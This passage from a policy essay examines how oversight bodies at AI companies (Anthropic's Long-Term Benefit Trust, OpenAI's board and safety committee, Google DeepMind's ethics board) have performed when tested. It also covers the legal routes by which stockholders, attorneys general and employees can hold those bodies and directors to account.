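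Anthropic's scaling policy goes further than SB 53 by letting any member of staff report a suspected breach of the policy. It also bars the company from using non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The law is stricter about follow-up, giving the person who complained a right to monthly updates. Someone who hears nothing for months may assume the company ignored the complaint, and then give up or go to a newspaper.

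The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report AI Act violations since August 2, 2026. It covers contractors and former employees, a much wider group than California's law protects. The European AI Office has also run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. These measures help information reach regulators, but they don't require a company to tell a trust or a safety committee.

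### Testing a channel with a past incident

A company can have all these channels on paper and still fail to use them. The best test is to pick something that went wrong and find out who knew about it, who told the oversight body, and when.

Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The table compares this case with OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

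| Question | Anthropic's missing filters | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| When did the first sign appear? | The gap began in May 2025; when anyone noticed is not public | May 2026, when a team saw agents exchanging messages |
| Who could have acted first? | Not public | Responders who linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on June 27 |
| When did the overseers learn, and from whom? | From management by August 2026, if Anthropic followed its policy | Not public |
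| When did the public learn? | August 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |

Outsiders can't fill in the most important row, but the overseers can, by asking for the records. A trustee or committee member could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose an incident that management did not suggest.** Managers naturally remember the cases they handled well. A better choice is an entry picked at random from the company's incident log, including a near miss that never became public.
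2. **Find the first person who knew.** Dated messages and error reports are better evidence than memories. The person may have seen only a small fault, as OpenAI's team did, and not understood its importance.
3. **Follow the news upward.** Record each person who received it and how long each one kept it. If it sat for three weeks with one manager, ask whether that manager had a product to launch.
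4. **Find the first message to the oversight body.** Note whether it came from management, an employee, an evaluator or a journalist.
5. **Read the reports from the period in between.** Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report while the filters were still off. If that report described them as covering all use, its authors either did not know the facts or did not share them.
6. **Ask what the body could still have changed.** A committee that hears about a faulty safeguard the day before a launch can delay the launch. A committee that hears a month afterward can only ask for a repair.

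When the oversight body doesn't hear about a safety problem, the right fix depends on who in the company knew. If nobody had noticed the problem, the body needs better tests, and more meetings with managers won't help. If staff knew but managers did not, employees need a safer or simpler way to report. If managers knew and the body did not, the body should set a deadline for telling it, such as 72 hours after a serious incident, and treat a missed deadline as a reason to question the executive responsible.

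Overseers can also test the anonymous channel. After telling one lawyer or auditor about the test, they could submit a harmless, made-up complaint and time how long it takes to reach them.

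## What oversight bodies did when tested

Overseers can trace an incident through a company's internal records. Outsiders have to judge an oversight body by the few tests that became public.

| Body | Formal power | Event | What the body did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, from 2014 | Reportedly, control of any human-level AI | Google bought DeepMind | Held one known meeting | It lapsed |
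| Google's external AI council, 2019 | Advice | Employees objected to a member | Nothing | Google canceled it after nine days |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, 2022 | Approval before deployment | Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India | Approved the test afterward | The test ran without prior approval |
| OpenAI's non-profit board, 2023 | Dismissal of the chief executive | Directors lost trust in Sam Altman | Dismissed him | He returned, and three of the four directors left the board |
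| Anthropic's Trust, 2023–2026 | Election of directors | Its rights to seats took effect | Elected four directors, three of them many months late | It had a working majority only briefly |
| Anthropic's Trust, April 2026 | Advice on releases | Claude Mythos Preview was ready | Reportedly encouraged a limited release | Anthropic limited the release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, since 2024 | Halting a release | Major releases | Formally requested two delays, according to its chair | Little public detail |

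### Google and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, and DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a signed agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. On paper, the board had more power than Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's committee has today.

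Google never published the names of the board's members. The board first met in 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, who was a member. No later meeting is publicly known. One weakness was that the board's main power depended on an invention that might be decades away. Until then, its members had nothing to decide and Google had little reason to convene them.

DeepMind's founders also spent years seeking legal autonomy from Google. They wanted a structure like a non-profit's, so that no single company would control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that an ethics board, mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee DeepMind's work instead. The founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold the company. Anthropic's founders avoided this mistake by writing an early version of the Trust into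 their first investment documents. The failed talks don't show whether an independent DeepMind would have been safer, since no dangerous model was involved.

Google announced an external AI council on March 26, 2019, and planned for it to meet four times that year. One of its eight members, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon declined to serve. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google canceled the council on April 4, before it had met.

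The episode therefore provides no evidence about whether outside advisers give good advice, but it does show that employees can destroy an oversight body that their own management supports. OpenAI's directors had this example more than four years before employees revolted against them.

### A safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI set up their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review their most capable models before either company deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on a small number of Bing users in India without first getting the board's approval. When The New York Times asked about the test in June 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that the test had used GPT-4 and that the board's approval came afterward.

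OpenAI's directors found out by chance when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a board meeting, according to a 2025 account by Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

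The joint board's approval was required before deployment, which is the mandate a cautious designer would choose. But such a rule works only if something stops a team that ignores it, and the engineers in India evidently could switch the model on without the board's agreement. A company can make this much harder by setting up its systems so that no one can serve a new model to customers until the approval is on file.

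The test caused no known harm, and one lapse doesn't show how often the board's process failed. The lapse did more damage to Altman's relationship with his directors, who now had reason to doubt that management would tell them when someone skipped a safety step.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and the three outsiders could outvote Altman and Brockman, and no investor had the right to remove a director.

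On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

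Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The two sides negotiated but could not agree. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman to return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

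Late on **Tuesday, November 21**, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Nobody disputed that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. They lost because the company would have been worth very little without its staff, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for the staff to leave together. The employees also had money at stake. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that they held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. A planned share sale that would have let them cash out some of it was now in doubt. Many also seem to have admired Altman and thought the directors had behaved recklessly.

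The directors gave the public, the staff and the investors, who might have supported them, only one vague phrase to explain Altman's firing. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, based largely on material from Murati. Murati also signed the employees' letter, so the directors lost the support of both executives who had helped them build their case.

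Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of it. They were probably right, but they could have kept the plan secret until Friday and still had a detailed explanation ready to publish that afternoon.

#### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and the company published a summary of the findings in March 2024. As Stokel-Walker recounts, the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety. The summary also ruled out the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as causes. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It criticized the directors for acting quickly, without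 a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns.

Toner's account is mostly about what Altman kept from the board. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She accused him of trying to push her off the board after she published a research paper he disliked. Taylor, by then the board's chair, responded by citing the review's conclusion that the board had not fired Altman over safety.

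These accounts can be reconciled. No particular model caused the dismissal, and Toner doesn't claim that one did. But a board can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety processes, even when every current product is harmless. A "breakdown in trust" can therefore be a safety problem as well as a personal quarrel.

The evidence for either account is incomplete. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, and the board that commissioned the review was formed as a result of Altman's return. Toner and McCauley had their own reputations to defend. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024, as quoted in TIME, that without outside oversight, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable".

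#### How far the lesson extends

The crisis at OpenAI is strong evidence that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive can fail within days if nearly all the staff oppose its use. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of AI Lab Watch's post about Anthropic's Trust distinguishes bodies that are "ineffective by design" from those "ineffective in practice". OpenAI's board was well designed for independence but failed in practice.

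The crisis is much weaker evidence about the power to halt a release. Dismissing a popular founder threatens everyone's job and shares, while delaying a model by a month threatens much less, and some employees would probably support it. OpenAI's directors also made avoidable mistakes, so their defeat doesn't prove that a better-prepared board would have lost.

The directors who left had obtained some concessions, though they were no longer on the board to enforce them. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman agreed to the WilmerHale investigation. He did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after the investigation had finished.

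### How late the Trust's directors arrived

Anthropic's investors and clients asked that weekend whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. He later told TIME that even directors chosen by the Trust owe duties to the stockholders, so they probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had.

That explanation is only partly convincing. Boards with ordinary duties to stockholders regularly dismiss chief executives, and a public benefit corporation's directors have more room than most to justify doing so. A simpler reason that directors appointed by the Trust couldn't remove anyone in November 2023 is that Anthropic had not announced any such directors, although the Trust's first appointment had been due two months earlier.

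The table matches each seat with the next director to join. The dates for the first three rights come from AI Lab Watch and TIME, which both drew on Anthropic's founding documents. The fourth date comes from Zinner's account of the final prospectus.

| Seat | Right took effect | Director | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023, as planned | Jay Kreps | May 29, 2024 | About 8 months |
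| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings | May 2025 | About 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell | February 13, 2026 | About 15 months |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | Between February 13 and May 18, 2026 | At most 3½ months |

Narasimhan's date is given as a range because the archived copy of Anthropic's announcement is undated. Anthropic (2026) did not list him among the directors when Liddell joined, but he appears in an organization chart by Palazzolo (2026), last updated on May 18.

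The announcement of Narasimhan's appointment also shows that the Trust chose Liddell. Anthropic stated that the appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority on the board, which then had seven members. The Trust had not appointed the Amodeis or Yasmin Razavi, so it must have appointed the other four, including Liddell.

That majority ended when Kreps resigned in May 2026, leaving the seat that loops found empty in October. The Trust had been entitled to elect most of the board since November 2024, but the directors it had elected were a majority for at most three and a half of the 23 months from then until October 2026.

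Counting each seat's months separately, the Trust was entitled to its four seats for a total of about 95 months from September 2023 to early October 2026. Nobody elected by the Trust held the seat for 37 to 41 of those months, or about 40% of the time.

#### Three possible explanations

The trustees may have lacked time to fill the vacant board seats. The second and third seats both came due while the Trust was down to three members, who had to look for new trustees as well as directors.

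There was another obstacle to filling the third seat. In November 2024, the Trust was entitled to fill three of the five seats on Anthropic's board, but Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi already held three. The Trust would have had to replace one of them or adopt one as its own choice. By February 2026, the board had grown to seven seats, which left room for a third Trust appointee without removing anyone. The trustees may have been waiting for the board to expand rather than forcing out a co-founder.

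A less favorable possibility is that the trustees avoided appointments management didn't want, or that Anthropic was in no hurry to help them. AI Lab Watch complained in 2024 that the company had not said whether the first election had taken place, or even who was on the board. Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment shortly afterward. Commenters suspected a connection, but a search for a director takes months, so the criticism affected at most the timing of the announcement.

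No public evidence shows which explanation is right, but the dates show that the Trust treated its right to elect a majority as something it could use gradually. Nobody has identified a board vote that went differently because a seat was empty, so the delays are not evidence that Anthropic took a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Because of the delays, though, the Trust had chosen only two of the five directors in 2025, so anyone who wrote that year that it controlled Anthropic's board was describing a right it had not fully used.

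The speed of the fourth appointment is a good sign. Under four months is a reasonable time to recruit the chief executive of a large drug company. At that pace, counting from when the Trust noticed the vacancy, Kreps would have had a successor by September.

### The Mythos release

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, the company gave the model to selected organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's trustees had encouraged this limited release.

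The Financial Times report is the only public one that links the Trust to a decision about a particular model. Readers should check whether later mentions of the trustees' role add a new source, because articles that only repeat the Financial Times are not additional evidence.

The trustees could recommend this restriction but not order it. Their influence may still have been greater than usual, because the decision was made in or near the few months when their directors were a majority.

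"Encouraged" could describe several quite different conversations:

- The trustees proposed a limited release when the executives were planning a broad one.
- The executives were undecided, and the trustees' advice settled the matter.
- The executives presented a plan for a limited release, and the trustees told them it was a good idea.

The first would be strong evidence that the Trust works. The third would mean only that the trustees were kept informed and agreed. No public record shows which conversation took place, when, or which trustees took part.

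Anthropic's executives had their own reasons to be careful. A model that found serious flaws in widely used software could have caused a scandal if criminals had got hold of it, and giving defenders early access was good for the company's reputation. Dario Amodei later cited the restriction in defense of his own record. He said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

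PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched two models of the same class on June 9, about two months after the limited release. If Amodei was counting back from that launch, the company began holding Mythos in early February. Advice from the trustees could have shaped the whole plan at that point, but by April most of the work was probably done. An evaluator who could ask the trustees only one question should ask when they first discussed the model.

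The case also can't show what happens when the trustees and the executives disagree, because both apparently wanted a limited release. A more revealing test would be a model that management wanted to launch but the trustees wanted to hold back for another month. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust. Future commentaries would be a good place for the trustees to describe such a disagreement once the model was safely on sale.

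### The record of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the clearest power to stop a release, but it had almost no public record in its first year. In November 2025, the Associated Press asked its chair, Zico Kolter, whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter said the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

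He later testified in legal proceedings that the committee had formally requested two delays. Such testimony is more credible than a press release because a witness who lies can be punished, and it is enough to reject the claim that the committee has never used its power.

The testimony doesn't show how much the delays achieved. Holding a model for three weeks while engineers repaired a safeguard would be an important success, whereas holding it for two days while somebody finished a report would be routine. To distinguish between such cases, an evaluator needs the planned launch date, the actual date, the evidence the committee asked for, and any change that followed. Kolter also leads the committee whose performance he describes, and the executives who received the requests have given no public account.

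Even when a delay is public, outsiders may not be able to tell whether an oversight body caused it. In July 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would postpone an open-weight model because it needed more time for safety tests. The company released it on August 5. Altman didn't mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and the announcement could have been the same whether the committee asked for the extra tests, staff did, or Altman decided by himself.

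#### Why silence is weak evidence

For most OpenAI releases, there is no public sign that the committee objected. This could be because the committee approves whatever management sends it. It could also be because the committee is successful, since managers who expect its members to reject a weak safeguard will strengthen it before the meeting.

A rough calculation shows that a committee's public silence is only weak evidence that it is passive. Suppose an active committee would intervene publicly in one release out of 20, and a passive one never would. The chance that an active committee makes no public intervention in ten releases is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after ten such releases, lower the chance that the committee is active from 50% to about 37%.

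After 40 releases the same calculation gives about 11%, so a long silence would eventually be a bad sign, but only if the public normally heard about interventions. Kolter's refusal to answer in 2025 shows that it did not, at least then. If an active committee's work always stays secret, even a long silence is not evidence either way.

Once a year, the committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed, how long each delay lasted and how often the company changed a safeguard as a result. This could make its record informative without revealing anything dangerous. Readers could then tell a committee that delayed two releases out of five from one that delayed two out of 50.

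Astra would be a good case to start with. Its quick release after the Critical rating could mean that the committee had followed the model for weeks and was satisfied by September, or that it received the file only at the end. The minutes would show how many questions the members asked before September 1.

### Early signs of failure

An empty seat is the easiest warning sign for outsiders to see. A vacancy of two or three months is normal when a body wants a well-qualified member without conflicts of interest. After six months, someone should have to explain the delay publicly, and after a year, an evaluator should assume that the company is content to leave the seat empty. The Trust's second and third appointments each took more than six months, without a public explanation. Announcing the date each right takes effect would also help outsiders, who learned of the Trust's schedule mainly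 from people who had obtained the certificate.

Late notice usually starts with small things. OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter a year before they dismissed Altman, and about the India test from an employee in a hallway. Neither was a catastrophe, but together they showed that management did not think it had to tell the board. A body can keep a simple log of important events, recording when each happened, when members heard about it and who told them. If members have twice heard first from a journalist or by accident, they should insist on a new reporting rule then, while nobody's job is at stake.

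Support among staff is harder to measure. Two useful signs are whether ordinary researchers have ever met a member of the body without an executive in the room, and whether they can say what the body is for. Google announced its council without giving staff any part in choosing it, and OpenAI's directors asked 770 employees to trust their judgment over that of a chief executive the employees saw every week. Regular open meetings with staff would take perhaps two days of a trustee's time each year. They would not guarantee support, especially when employees stand to lose money, but they would give staff some reason to listen to the body before signing a protest letter.

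A body that never explains its routine decisions will find it hard to explain a drastic one. Before taking such a step, members should write the statement they will publish that day, with at least two concrete examples and an answer to the first question employees will ask: what happens to their jobs and shares. If they can't write it because the evidence is too weak, they aren't ready to act. If the evidence is strong but confidential, they can name a respected outsider who has read it and is willing to say so.

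The difficulty Toner described remains. Board members who consult staff and investors in advance may give the chief executive time to organize against them, but if they consult nobody, they will act alone. A temporary suspension avoids part of this problem. The board could have placed Altman on paid leave for 30 days, appointed an investigator and promised the staff a report. Employees might still have revolted, but they would have found it harder to demand the directors' resignation over an inquiry than over an unexplained dismissal.

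## Making the overseers answer to someone

Overseers who do nothing may never have to defend themselves, whereas a board that dismisses a chief executive has to defend the decision within days. Suppose Anthropic's trustees left a board seat empty for two years and approved every Risk Report without reading it. They elect their own successors, so no outsider could vote them out at the end of their terms. To hold them to account, someone else would need a legal right to act, enough information to see the problem, and a reason to make the effort.

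Often no one has a reason to hold overseers to account for interfering too little. Executives and investors will complain about too much interference, because delays cost money, but too little costs them nothing until there is a disaster. The people a disaster would hurt most usually have no right to sue.

### Who can enforce the trust agreement

If a trustee neglects money held for a child, the child can sue through a guardian. Anthropic's Trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiary who could sue, so the trust agreement names who can enforce it, as Delaware's purpose trust statute permits. Those named include the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders, but Morley and colleagues did not specify in 2023 how large or long-standing a group must be.

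Sharma found that the agreement Anthropic filed in October 2026 requires outside stockholders to hold at least 10% of the voting power for a year before they sue, and to keep it until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. The company, the voting trustees and the holder of the Class F share each have a separate right to enforce the agreement.

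Few outsiders could meet that threshold. Anthropic has at most about 11.4 billion Class A shares, so a group might need up to 1.14 billion of them, worth about $95 billion at the offering price. That is slightly more than all the shares sold in the public offering. Investors who first bought in that offering would also have to wait until November 2027. Amazon and Google could contribute little, because their Class N stock generally has no vote.

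*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the worry that profit-seeking stockholders could use this right against the trustees. The high threshold removes most of that worry, because a hedge fund that wanted a faster release would struggle to meet it. However, the company and the founders don't need a 10% stake to use the right, and they are the ones the Trust most needs to restrain.

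The lawyers gave the company this right because they thought the trustees' independence had to be "balanced by accountability". They also wanted the trustees to keep a close working relationship with Anthropic. The company is a sensible enforcer in some ways, since it can see whether trustees attend meetings and can afford a lawsuit. If a trustee leaked a model's secrets to a rival, Anthropic would have the evidence and a strong motive to sue.

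The company would have little motive to sue trustees who were merely passive. An executive who has just launched a model without difficulty won't ask a judge to make the trustees more demanding, and the founders gain influence when one of the Trust's board seats stays empty. The remaining possibility is a suit by another trustee, but that trustee would need the votes of the inactive colleagues for re-election within a year. Anyone reading the agreement should also check whether one trustee can sue alone.

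A better design would add an enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a retired judge, who could read the trustees' minutes and draw on a fund for legal costs. A charitable trust would already have had a public enforcer, because state attorneys general normally supervise charities.

The trustees themselves might also need to go to court. A separate agreement, described by Morley and colleagues, lets them request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. If the company used one of these exceptions to hide a failed safety test, the trustees could sue, but replacing a director would probably be faster.

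### Suing the directors of a public benefit corporation

Stockholders can also sue the directors whom the Trust elects. The requirements depend on what they accuse the directors of.

| Claim | Stock the plaintiffs need | Value at the $83 offering price |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees broke the trust agreement | 10% of the relevant votes, for a year before the suit and throughout it | Up to about $95 billion |
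| The directors failed to balance the interests of stockholders, affected people and the public purpose | 2% of all shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | $2 million |
| The directors failed to monitor a central risk | Any amount, held since the failure occurred | $83, for one share |

The share sale made it far easier to bring the second kind of suit, which Delaware created to enforce a company's public purpose. While Anthropic was private, only holders of at least 2% of its shares could bring one, a stake worth about $28 billion at the offering price. Now a stockholder with roughly 24,100 shares can. The Trust apparently cannot sue alone, because it owns a single share with no economic value. It would need other stockholders to join it, although it can dismiss its own directors without going to court.

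Winning a suit is much harder than qualifying to bring one. Delaware law protects a director's decision if the director was informed, had no conflicting interest, and made a choice that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A typical certificate of incorporation also spares directors from paying damages for balancing interests poorly, unless they had a conflict of interest.

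In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this protection in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) reports that MPower was short of money in early 2025, and two of its largest lenders, which already owned about 25.5% of its common stock, offered a rescue deal. It let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, well below the price in the previous funding round, and could have given them 85% of the company. A special committee of three directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote.

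Some stockholders sued, alleging that the committee's financial adviser had made no serious effort to find a better offer. In an ordinary company, a board that sells control usually has to seek the best price, a rule named after the *Revlon* case. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to maximize the price, because they must also consider the company's purpose and people other than stockholders. It left open whether judges should still examine such sales more closely than ordinary business decisions.

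The stockholders then had to overcome the statutory protection, and they failed on every part. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested. Their complaint about the search for offers concerned only the stockholders' money, not the students or the public purpose. They did not argue that the deal was so one-sided that no reasonable person would accept it. The court dismissed the case and barred them from bringing it again.

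Under the decision, Anthropic's directors could turn down a rich buyer with a poor safety record, and investors could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that the price was higher. But the same protection covers careless directors. Suppose a board spends an hour on a report about biological weapons, asks two questions and allows the release. Unless a plaintiff can show that the directors were badly informed or had a personal interest, a court is unlikely to decide whether that review was enough.

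It is also unclear what future plaintiffs must prove. In Morrison Foerster's summary, they must show that directors unreasonably failed to become informed "as to all three" interests. If that means a separate failure on each one, directors who studied the profits carefully and ignored the danger to the public would be safe. It would make more sense to treat neglect of any one interest as a failure. The MPower stockholders complained about only one interest, so the court did not have to deal with a board that had considered only profits.

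### The duty to watch for central risks

Directors of any Delaware company, including a public benefit corporation, must try in good faith to set up a way for the board to learn about the company's central risks, and they must respond to serious warnings. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 decision by the Delaware Supreme Court, is an example of failed board oversight. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The plaintiffs used board records to argue that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The court let the case go ahead because safe food was essential to a company that made only ice cream.

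An AI company's board could fail in the same way if it had no procedure for hearing about dangerous models. Unlike a suit about balancing interests, a suit over this failure requires no minimum stake, and a proven breach counts as disloyalty, so directors lose their usual protection against damages. Stockholders with a proper purpose can also demand board and committee minutes before they sue, although the company can insist on confidentiality.

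Anthropic's safety and risk committee, its Risk Reports and its quarterly summaries of staff complaints would all help its directors defend themselves. The duty requires a genuine effort rather than good results, so a board with a reporting system can make a terrible decision and still win. Courts have also been more willing to punish boards for ignoring legal violations than for taking business risks, and directors can call a release a business risk if it breaks no law. Laws such as California's SB 53 strengthen these suits by creating specific duties that plaintiffs can show a board ignored.

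The duty applies to directors and senior executives but not to Anthropic's trustees, whose obligations come from the trust agreement and trust law. A stockholder could therefore sue a director who ignored a warning but would need 10% of the votes to sue the trustees who kept that director in office. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, are directors of a charity that public officials supervise.

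### Attorneys general and regulators

The attorneys general of California and Delaware own no shares in OpenAI and lose nothing when it delays a model. Both obtained written commitments from the company in a settlement in October 2025. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protected the public better than earlier proposals would have.

California's attorney general can demand what the memorandum provides for, including advance notice of certain changes and copies of amendments to the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right. Because the office supervises charities, it can also require documents and sworn testimony and sue directors who betray a charity's purpose. Delaware's attorney general has similar authority over charities.

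Neither office appears to have publicly used the 2025 commitments against OpenAI as of early December 2026. The offices may have asked questions privately, and the commitments may have discouraged OpenAI from making some changes. Their clearest success came earlier, when they pressed OpenAI to change its restructuring plan while it still needed them not to object. They have less leverage now that the restructuring is complete.

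The notice requirements also don't cover neglect. OpenAI must report changes to the committee's authority, but it would have nothing to report if the members kept their powers and stopped using them. A confidential annual letter from the committee's chair, listing the releases the committee had reviewed and the reports that arrived late, would give both offices something to investigate.

Anthropic has no equivalent supervisor, since it is a for-profit company and its Trust is not a charity. Regulators can still act on particular breaches. For example, SB 53 lets California penalize a company for violating its published safety framework, but it doesn't let the state remove a trustee or order the Trust to fill a seat.

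Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe the Trust accurately. Investors can sue over materially false statements in a registration statement, however small their stake. But securities law allows a company to have a weak oversight body as long as it describes that body accurately. Anthropic also had to state on the cover of its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not approved the shares or judged whether the document was adequate, so the listing is not official approval of the Trust.

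### Employees and customers

Anthropic's employees vote on one kind of dispute between the Trust and the board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, one of the Trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the board's nominating committee rejects the Trust's candidate for that seat, or refuses to let the Trust dismiss the director without cause, the employees decide the matter by vote.

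This gives the committee less than a veto over the fourth seat. To block a candidate, the founders would have to persuade the staff as well. It also makes the trustees answer to people who know the company, because a plainly unsuitable candidate could lose. The Trust can apparently dismiss the designated director without the committee's consent for cause, such as misconduct.

However, the vote doesn't solve the problem of inactive trustees. If they never nominate anyone, the committee has no nominee to refuse and the staff have nothing to vote on. An additional rule could let employees call for a nomination once a seat has been empty for six months.

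Otherwise, staff can raise concerns mostly with the company itself. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency system for possible harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the scaling policy. All three deal with what the company does, so an employee who thinks the trustees are neglecting their duties needs a separate route, perhaps to the independent enforcer proposed above.

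Large customers have leverage even without shares or votes. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have problems fixed, and, where feasible, a right to leave the contract. A bank that relies on Claude could ask for notice if Anthropic weakened the Trust's powers. This clause would mainly protect the bank, but Anthropic would also lose money if several large customers left over the change.

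### The investors' objection

Public stockholders complain that they are paying for a company they can't influence. Lichtenberg reports that large investors have opposed unequal voting rights for years, but the practice has spread. In 2025, 41% of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

As a "controlled company", Anthropic also doesn't have to meet Nasdaq's requirements for a majority-independent board and for independent committees on executive pay and nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee. The rationale for the exemption is that a controlling owner will look after the owners' interests, but Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust, which has no money in the company.

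The Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a rule that would have kept an executive off the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, can therefore sit on the committee, which is an odd result for safety because the committee can challenge the Trust over the designated seat. Anthropic could follow the rule voluntarily and fill the committee with independent directors.

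Investors also had to wait for the details. Four days before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described executives promoting the company's rising revenue to investors while the Trust's terms were still undisclosed. The October filing included the trust agreement, which largely answered that criticism, but some investors remained uneasy. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, published a letter on November 10 urging caution about the offering. It had already asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the offering.

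Anthropic's reply begins with the argument in its 2023 announcement that directors needed suitable incentives for decisions whose consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic". Giving investors the deciding vote on the board would restore the pressure that the Trust is meant to resist. The company also warned buyers on the cover of the prospectus about its "novel capital and corporate governance structure", and anyone who disliked the terms could decline to buy.

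That is a good answer to an investor who wants faster releases, but a weaker one to a pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies. A catastrophe caused by AI would hurt nearly everything such a fund owns, so it has a financial reason to want careful oversight, and it could act if the trustees and founders became complacent. But Anthropic's structure gives the fund no more influence than it gives a short-term trader.

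A company could give stockholders a way to complain without giving them control. It could hold an annual nonbinding vote on the oversight body's performance, which would show whether long-term investors were worried. It could also lower the threshold for enforcing the trust agreement to 1% of stock for claims that trustees had failed to act, and keep it at 10% for claims that they had overreached. The lower threshold would still require about $9 billion of stock, enough to discourage frivolous suits, but a few large pension funds could meet it together.

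### Whether companies can govern themselves

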